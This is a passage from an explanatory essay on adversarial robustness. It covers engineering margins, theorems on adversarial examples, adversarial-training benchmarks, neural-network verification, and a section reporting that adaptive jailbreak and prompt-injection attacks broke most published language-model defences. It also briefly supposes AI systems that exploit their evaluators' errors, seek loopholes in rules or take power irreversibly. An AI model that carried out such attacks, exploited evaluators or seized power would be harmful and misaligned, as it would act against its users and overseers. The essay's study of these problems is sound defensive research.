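A commenter on the essay distinguishes sampling from searching, using the example of a video game in which random button presses beat the first boss less than once in 10^100 attempts. A model trained on random play can safely imitate more of it, but a winning play is so rare that producing one is as hard as searching for it. Another commenter adds that the training data contain no winning plays, so the model's accuracy on ordinary play gives no guarantee about them. However, image generators often do well when people ask for combinations that were surely absent from their training data.

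People who apply security thinking to alignment have to assume that future systems will search hard enough to find their evaluators' errors, that some of these errors will make a bad action score higher than any good one, and that the damage will happen before anybody can correct it. The reward-model experiments support the first two assumptions but don't test the third. The critics have to assume that developers can stop the search in time, or that the resulting mistakes will be visible and easy to fix. The gradual decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues found makes this more plausible, provided that somebody keeps measuring that quality.

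A search in a few random directions is far from thorough, but it can still find errors that noise would not reveal. This makes the critics' first premise harder to rely on, at least for image classifiers.

### What high-reliability engineering can offer

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions, including detailed specifications with acceptable error tolerances. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, responds to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Byrnes worked for several years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

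Engineers of this kind, as Byrnes describes them, know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They have models that predict its performance from its components. They collect large amounts of test data to compare with the models, because a pass-or-fail result could hide a mistake in the theory. His colleagues could not test their spacecraft instrument in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but they understood it well enough that it worked there the first time.

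Byrnes thinks this approach doesn't yet fit artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. A bridge designer can specify how far a bridge may sway in a given wind, but nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a similar specification for Amazon in 1994, because much of what the company later did hadn't been invented yet. A list of things the AI must not do wouldn't solve the problem either. If the AI follows only the letter of the list, it can look for loopholes, and nobody knows how to make sure it follows the spirit.

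Yet Byrnes thinks these practices, or something equivalent, are necessary. Such systems would have to behave well the first time they could take power irreversibly, because there would be no second attempt. He suggests that a specification might describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

One commenter proposed a smaller goal, such as making a language model succeed 99.99% of the time at a narrow task. Byrnes replied that this confuses reliability with robustness. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but work 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. Its makers couldn't predict how it would do in the rain from how it did on the track unless they understood the car deeply. He thinks language models can become very reliable in familiar situations, but notes that nobody has made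 one that users can't jailbreak.

Another commenter suggested that a data centre full of AI systems could use redundancy, as engineers do to build dependable machines from undependable parts. If 99.9% of the systems behaved well, they could watch the rest. This works only if the systems fail independently. The image classifiers that shared adversarial examples failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to doubt that copies of one model, or models with similar training, would fail independently.

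Byrnes's argument depends on the assumptions that the conditions of use will be very different from any safe test and that a serious failure will be permanent. Both are plausible for an AI that runs companies and invents technology without supervision. Neither is true of a program that sorts holiday photographs, whose makers can let it fail and then fix it.

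## Could an accurate network be free of adversarial examples?

The small margins discussed so far belong to particular trained networks. Better training might enlarge them, as more careful manufacture reduced the dents in early test cylinders, or the task itself may force small margins on any accurate classifier. Some theorems support each possibility, and their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the data.

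### Why rare errors can be close to everything

The pessimistic theorems rely on concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent inputs, and not too heavily on any one of them, nearly always stays close to its average. If you toss 10,000 coins, for example, the number of heads will almost certainly be within 200 of 5,000.

Suppose a classifier takes such a sequence of tosses as its input and errs only when there are more than 5,116 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. Half of all sequences have at least 5,000 heads, and changing 117 tails to heads in any of these, little more than 1% of the tosses, makes the classifier err. An attacker who can change 117 tosses therefore raises the error rate from about 1% to at least 50%.

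Putting the errors somewhere else doesn't help, because this arrangement already keeps them as far from other sequences as possible. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for coin tosses, a theorem about how small the boundary of a region can be. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it to prove that for n random bits, any classifier with a fixed error rate has errors within a number of changes proportional to √n. With a million coins, the attacker needs about 1,160 changes, or 0.12% of the input.

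### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect in trained networks. Their task was to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Measuring an input's distance from the centre solves this task perfectly.

One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search restricted to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

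Gilmer and colleagues proved that this doesn't depend on the kind of network. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile from the previous section. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. Making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles the margin.

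The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose score is a weighted sum of squares, and it learned a perfect boundary when the supply of training points was unlimited. With only a million training points, it still passed a test of 20 million points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

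*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results of this kind, which assume that the classifier makes some errors, from results that follow from the geometry of the task and so hold for every classifier. Only the second kind could rule out a perfect network.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for every classifier. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each colour value between 0 and 1. The classifier must give every point in the cube a label. For any class that gets at most half the cube, a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

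1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is the greatest density of the class anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the images are spread evenly.

Suppose U is 1 and ε is 2.5, the average distance at which the search on AlexNet found errors. The probability then differs from 1 by less than 10^-18. But a U of 1 means that the images are spread evenly over the cube, and such images look like static. If each of the 150,528 values in photographs of one class could vary over only half its range, U would be 2^150,528. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, more than the distance of about 97 between two quite different photographs. Real photographs are much more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

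Real images may even lie on a sheet with no volume, which would make U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every pixel gives the sheet some volume. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, as did the theorem Ford and colleagues used, and U still can't be too large.

The earlier point about splitting pixels into identical copies extends beyond linear classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if you enlarge every digit by repeating its pixels, the L2 perturbation that no classifier can withstand grows in proportion. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Both collections have ten classes and almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which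 lowers U. That is plausible, though the two collections differ in many other ways.

MNIST digits provide more direct evidence that the data don't force the margin to be small. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covers 1% of the digits and whose average distance from the digits is 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a margin about five times as large at a similar error rate.

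### Images of different classes are far apart

If a cat and a dog could look almost identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether images with different labels are ever this similar in four standard image datasets. For every training image, they found the nearest one with a different label, using the L-infinity distance.

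| Collection | Usual perturbation in attacks | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value. Half that distance is more than three times the usual perturbation. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

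Yang and colleagues then give a formula for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the slope is at most 1. For a cat, the distance to the nearest cat is 0 and the distance to the nearest dog is at least 0.212, so the gap between them is at least 0.212. Because both distances can change, the gap shrinks by at most twice the amount the input moves, and the safe distance is at least 0.212/2 = 0.106.

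"The nearest member of each class" has to cover every cat that could appear, not just the cats in the training set. Separation is also a weaker condition than it looks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point out that random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a function with a modest slope can fit any labels, even random ones. The function just needs a smooth bump over each training point, and it would be robust on the training data but useless on new data.

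So the existence of a robust classifier is little evidence that training can find one. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network withstood their attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of new ones. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and emphasises the amount of training data.

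### Is continuity the obstacle?

*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2023) proposes that networks fail to be both robust and accurate because their scores are continuous. This is nearly the opposite of what Parnas's argument would suggest.

Suppose we have a good continuous classifier for each of several overlapping regions of the input space and want to join them into one. Two classifiers may give different scores where their regions overlap, and we must smooth out the difference without moving the boundary between the classes. Barati and colleagues prove that, in certain spaces of complex numbers, this is possible only if a single holomorphic function (a very smooth kind of function) is zero exactly on the boundary. If the space has holes, such a function may not exist.

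They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that real images have boundaries like this. As a general claim, it also conflicts with the formula from Yang and colleagues. The distance to a set is continuous everywhere, whatever the shape of the set or the surrounding space, so a continuous score can always robustly separate classes that are a positive distance apart. Barati and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues rely on smoothing local classifiers together, but the formula doesn't do this.

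Such boundaries may still be hard for continuous networks to learn. To test this, Barati and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary digits, another on adversarial examples that a detector had caught, and a third on both. The two specialists scored 89.0% and 90.0% on new examples of the kind they were trained on, while the combined classifier scored 88.6% and 88.0% on those same kinds. These losses are small, and the two specialists together have twice as many parameters as the combined classifier. Switching between specialists would not necessarily stop an attacker either, since one who knew about both could evade both. On CIFAR-10 their classifier was right only 25% of the time, so they drew no conclusion there.

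Yang and colleagues had already trained a continuous network that was both accurate and robust on MNIST. It correctly classified 99.6% of ordinary digits, slightly more than the same network after ordinary training, and 98.7% under attack. Their perturbations were a third of the size that Barati and colleagues used, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that a continuous network can have a useful margin on digits. Barati and colleagues call the question open.

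### What human vision adds

People still see the original object in the altered photographs that AlexNet classified as ostriches. This shows that the task has a margin, because the right answer, as people judge it, doesn't change when the pixels shift by two brightness levels. It only partly shows that an accurate classifier can be robust. Petersen and Zech's definition of an adversarial example makes people the judges, so nobody who looks carefully can be fooled by one.

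Perturbations can affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported images that fooled both computer vision systems and people who had little time to look. The experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also used perturbations that changed what people reported seeing.

Researchers cannot compute the slope of a brain as they can for a network, so they have to use networks as substitutes when they look for human errors. People's true margin may therefore be smaller than these experiments suggest.

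### Useful but fragile patterns

Training may fail to find a robust classifier because fragile patterns help to classify images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed training images so that a network would, for instance, classify a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people, did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real cats, even though people don't notice them.

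A simplified example by Tsipras and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues discuss, shows why a network would use such patterns. Suppose one obvious feature identifies the class 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint features, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint feature predicts the class barely better than chance, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 toward the other class makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A network trained only for accuracy will rely on the faint features, while one that has to withstand the attack must largely ignore them.

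Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this example overlap, whereas those in real datasets don't. That is a good reason to doubt that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but it doesn't explain away the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns what networks actually learn.

### The price of fitting noisy data

Bubeck and Sellke offer a different explanation, which is that networks may be too small. Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples with d inputs each, and some of the labels are noisy. If it fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

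√(nd/p)

The proof again uses concentration of measure. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and take one fixed function with slope L. Its output stays near its average, so it can't often be near both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that the output is near it is at most about e^(−d/L²). The probability that the function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p parameters can compute about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

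CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so nd is about 154 million. The minimum slope for a network with 10 million parameters is √15.4, or about 3.9, times the minimum for one with 154 million. Only this ratio is meaningful, because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. The theorem also gives only a lower limit on the slope, so a bigger network can be smoother but won't necessarily be.

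The law has several assumptions:

- the labels contain noise, and the network fits them below the noise level;
- the inputs show strong concentration, or are a mixture of groups that do;
- the parameters are not enormous, and the network's output depends smoothly on them;
- the fit is measured by squared error and the slope in the L2 norm.

The noise assumption is realistic. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited collections is inaccurate or mislabelled. The concentration assumption is harder to check. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if the number of inputs is replaced by an "effective dimension", roughly the number of ways the images vary. They mention an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same effective dimension, nd would be only 2 million, and a network with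 10 million parameters would be large enough.

When Wu and colleagues drop the concentration assumption, the minimum falls to order √(n/p). By that rule, 50,000 parameters might be enough to fit CIFAR-10's training images robustly. They note that researchers have done this with about a million, far fewer than 154 million.

The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that jumps halfway between two training points. Because of the jump, it has no Lipschitz constant, yet each point has a margin of half the distance between the two points.

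Wu and colleagues prove another bound, of order n^(1/d), that applies to networks of any size, but it is weak in practice. For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 images and d is 3,072 input dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. Raising it to 2 would take around 10^925 images.

Recent theory has mostly connected these results to performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) finds that the n^(1/d) bound keeps the same order when errors under attack are considered. For the subset of functions with small errors, the paper's bound also depends on the size of the perturbation. The paper doesn't calculate this bound for a real network. It also reports that other researchers have extended the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classifiers, which weakens one of the assumptions above.

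A simpler result in the same paper bears more directly on training. Suppose noise alone causes an average squared error of 0.04 on new data, which no predictor can beat. A network memorises some of the noise and gets its training error down to 0.01. If an allowed perturbation can change its output by at most 0.05, its training error under attack is at most (0.1 + 0.05)², or 0.0225, but its error on new data is still at least 0.04. A gentle slope makes the network look robust on its training images, but doesn't undo the damage from memorising wrong labels. Stopping training before the network memorises the noise avoids the conditions of the law, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

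## How much margin has adversarial training gained?

The classes in the standard image collections are far enough apart to allow a useful margin, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Adversarial training aims for it directly, by training a network on perturbed inputs chosen to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2014. The version that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

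min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is a perturbation. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that makes the loss highest for the current weights. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were low for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network, and the size of the allowed perturbations would be a margin.

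### One training step

Suppose the training image is a frog from CIFAR-10 and the perturbation may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108. The program first moves every value to a random point within its range, such as 97 for this value. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves all 3,072 values by 2 in the direction that does. It repeats this step several times; Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds. If raising our value increases the loss every time, the value goes from 97 to 99, 101 and so on until it reaches the limit of 108. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which is still labelled "frog", and goes on to the next batch of images.

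The weight adjustment holds the perturbation fixed, although changing the weights may change which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, this shortcut still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth enough and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

The inner search has to be good. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network at large perturbation sizes with the one-step method from 2014 instead of the repeated search, it learned to handle that method's perturbations but had no resistance to the repeated search. They also tested the repeated search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It found many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that attacks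 which follow the slope won't find a much worse perturbation, though it doesn't rule out an isolated weak point that such attacks miss.

How well adversarial training works also depends on the size of the network. A small network trained against the full search assigned every image to the same class, although it classified accurately after ordinary training. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's idea that robust networks need to be larger, but it doesn't test their formula.

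Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by the strongest attack they tried. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

### The present record

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a threat model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has recorded it since 2020. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The table gives figures from April 2026 for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes instead of ten.

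| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, entry for Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. For another 1,997, AutoAttack finds an error within eight brightness levels, a barely visible change of about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. So just over a quarter of the images have a known error within that distance, and nobody has found one for the other 7,371.

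A robust accuracy of 73.71% is a large improvement on zero, but an engineer's safety factor of 1.5 is supposed to hold for every beam of a design. This robust accuracy is more like a delivery of beams in which a quarter will break under a slight overload, and the buyer may not know which ones.

Progress has slowed. The best October 2020 result still on the leaderboard is 65.87%, about 22 points above the entry for Mądry and colleagues, and the next four years added about eight points. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report slightly higher results in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, using a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and their networks were not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

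For the larger photographs of ImageNet, researchers usually let an attack change each pixel by at most four brightness levels. By 2023, the best adversarially trained networks of moderate size correctly classified a little over half of the attacked photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that minor changes to the network's design, mainly to the layers that first process the image, made a significant difference to robustness.

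Robust accuracy falls quickly as perturbations grow. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with a ten-round search had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at eight levels, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 training images would in principle allow a safe distance of about 27 levels.

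Robust networks are also somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, though how much less depends on the comparison. The best robust network scores only about one point below the ordinarily trained one in the table, but that ordinary network is old, and the robust one also trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses a stronger ordinary network, which gets 99.44% of CIFAR-10 images right. On unaltered images, the most robust network makes about eleven times as many mistakes as this one. The gap remains substantial when *VanillaBench* compares networks of the same design.

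### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 73.71% record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which investigated whether scale alone could solve the problem. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every image needs its own search. With ten rounds of search, a training step takes as much computation as running the network 27 times, compared with about three times for an ordinary step.

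They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of differing quality. Over more than 200 training runs, the loss followed a formula of this kind:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last term, E, doesn't depend on either size and falls only when the synthetic images become more realistic. The fitted exponents imply that the network and the data should grow at about the same rate, and that earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one point.

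The formula correctly predicted the losses for two generators not used to fit it, and Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach their record. It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available, whereas the record took a little over 10^21 operations.

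To find out why some errors should remain at the predicted plateau, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. The people did about 25% worse on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average score on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau.

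Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the attack had made the object look like something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. A change of eight brightness levels can do this, even though the nearest training images of different classes are 54 levels apart, because an image can become ambiguous long before it matches any real photograph of another class, particularly when it has only 32 by 32 pixels. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%, so it still misclassifies about a fifth of the attacked images that people can recognise.

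The exact plateau is less certain than the slow progress towards it. The forecast for 10^30 operations extends a curve from experiments around 10^21, a factor of about a billion, and those experiments covered one family of networks and one style of training. The human comparison used three raters who knew what the study was about. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that better algorithms are needed, and the slightly higher score from a transformer is consistent with that.

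### A margin in one norm

Adversarial training protects against the kind of perturbation used in its inner search, but it may not protect against others. For example, a network that withstands all L-infinity perturbations of size up to 8/255 is only guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations up to the same length, about 0.031. A perturbation within that L2 length cannot change any single colour value by more than 8/255, but a longer one can fall entirely on one colour value and exceed the limit. Researchers who train networks for the L2 norm usually test them at 0.5, about sixteen times as far.

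Trained networks may do better than this minimum, since resisting one kind of perturbation can help with another. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier, trained for the L-infinity norm, also resisted quite large L2 attacks. But its accuracy against L-infinity attacks dropped sharply soon after the perturbations exceeded 0.3, the size used in training.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four new attacks on ImageNet classifiers to test defences against attacks absent from training. The defences of the time gave "little robustness" to them. Later designs did somewhat better. Singh and colleagues' changes to their ImageNet networks helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which weren't used in training, than against the L-infinity attacks that were. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) Still,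 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists failure to transfer across threat models among the main limitations of adversarial training, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing leaderboard networks under several norms exposes failures that testing under one norm misses.

Engineers can list the main ways a beam fails and set a safety factor for each, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a picture can change and still show the same thing.

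### What a stronger attack can do

An attack can miss failures that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A weak attack can make it far too high. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.7, tested only with the one-step method. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

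Most published defences have failed in a less obvious way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. An attacker searches for errors by following the slope of the loss. A defence can spoil that slope, for example by processing the image in abrupt steps or at random, so that the search fails even though the errors are as close as before. Athalye and colleagues replaced the spoiled slope with an approximation and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not depend on this effect, and the network from Mądry and colleagues was still 47% accurate under attack.

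Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although the inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own.

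AutoAttack is automated, so this conclusion directly challenges the leaderboard. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, argues that its four attacks differ enough for at least one to work well where others fail badly. *RobustBench* (2020) adds a second safeguard by inviting outsiders to submit stronger attacks and flagging entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Submitted attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 71.28% to 64.20% and of another from 18.50% to 7.40%. A third defence adds an extra operation to the record network from Bartoldson and colleagues. It would lead the table with 75.28% on AutoAttack alone, but a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

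For networks that rely on adversarial training without such additions, the figures have hardly changed. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% in 2017, and the leaderboard's entry for their paper was 44.04% almost nine years later. An entry from October 2020 has fallen from 65.88% to 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, a new attack published in 2024 lowered the leading network's figure on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the test widely considered most reliable.

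This is good evidence that some image defences hold up. Many researchers had a reason to break these networks and a clear target in the threat model, but they made little progress in years of trying. The plain networks' true robust accuracy is probably close to the measured value for that norm and distance, though only a proof could guarantee this.

### Language models

The record for language models is much worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Attack success rates reported for most of the twelve had been near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

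Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks:

- MetaSecAlign allowed 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections to succeed, and 96% once the attacks adapted to it.
- StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested.
- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection.

The other defences did little better. Attack success rates against two that reword or rearrange the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four separate filters that screen the text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

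Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to the early history of image classifiers. Training those classifiers on weak attacks, or on attacks collected in advance, never made them lastingly robust. Lasting robustness required searching for new attacks during training, against the network's current weights. On this account, the three defences don't show that adversarial training fails for language models, because they left out or weakened that search.

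Putting that part back would take a lot of computation. The suffix search by Zou and colleagues takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. Bartoldson and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 21 runs of a network to perturb one training image. A search could use less computation, but the one-step experiments on images show that a network trained against too weak a search can learn to resist that search and remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Text also has no agreed equivalent of "eight brightness levels", so the developer would have to decide which attacks the search should cover. Other attacks could still succeed, as with KataGo's self-play.

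People can also find attacks that the automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since one success by any of them was enough. The study also gave its attackers generous computing resources, so its figures show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard that is for an ordinary attacker.

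Commercial models have become harder to attack by known methods. In Franco's 2026 tests, attack success rates stayed below 10%, even for adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues found far higher rates for published defences, though they used different attacks and requests. Franco's tests can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because they did not compare versions of a model trained with and without it.

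## Do mathematical certificates restore a margin?

A certificate is a proof that a network's answer stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one. That distance is the certified radius. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no error nearby, because a better attack might find one. Certificates are the closest counterpart of an engineer's margin, because they cover changes within that radius that nobody has tested, including any that an attacker might search for.

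Researchers obtain certificates by checking a trained network exhaustively, by building a network whose slope is small from the start, or by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common prediction. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Checking every case

If we knew which of a network's ReLUs were returning zero, the network would be linear, and finding the worst input in a region would be routine. But 300 ReLUs have about 10^90 combinations, so verification programs use bounds to rule out most of them at once.

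Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and a network copies it into two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. A program that tracks only the range of each neuron, here 0 to 1 for both, can only bound the output between −1 and 1. This bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Splitting the range of x in half lowers the upper bound to 0.5 in each half, which is enough. The best verification programs keep splitting wherever their bounds are inconclusive, but the number of pieces can double with every round of splitting. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) distinguishes complete methods, which can settle whether a requirement holds, from approximate ones, which may fail to prove a requirement that does hold.

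The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A typical requirement, in Albarghouthi's example, is that the network advises a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left. This requirement covers a range of flight conditions, whereas a certificate for an image covers only a small region around one picture.

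When researchers first checked these networks, each question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Verification programs now compete every year on tasks like this. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample gives engineers exact flight conditions in which a network breaks the requirement.

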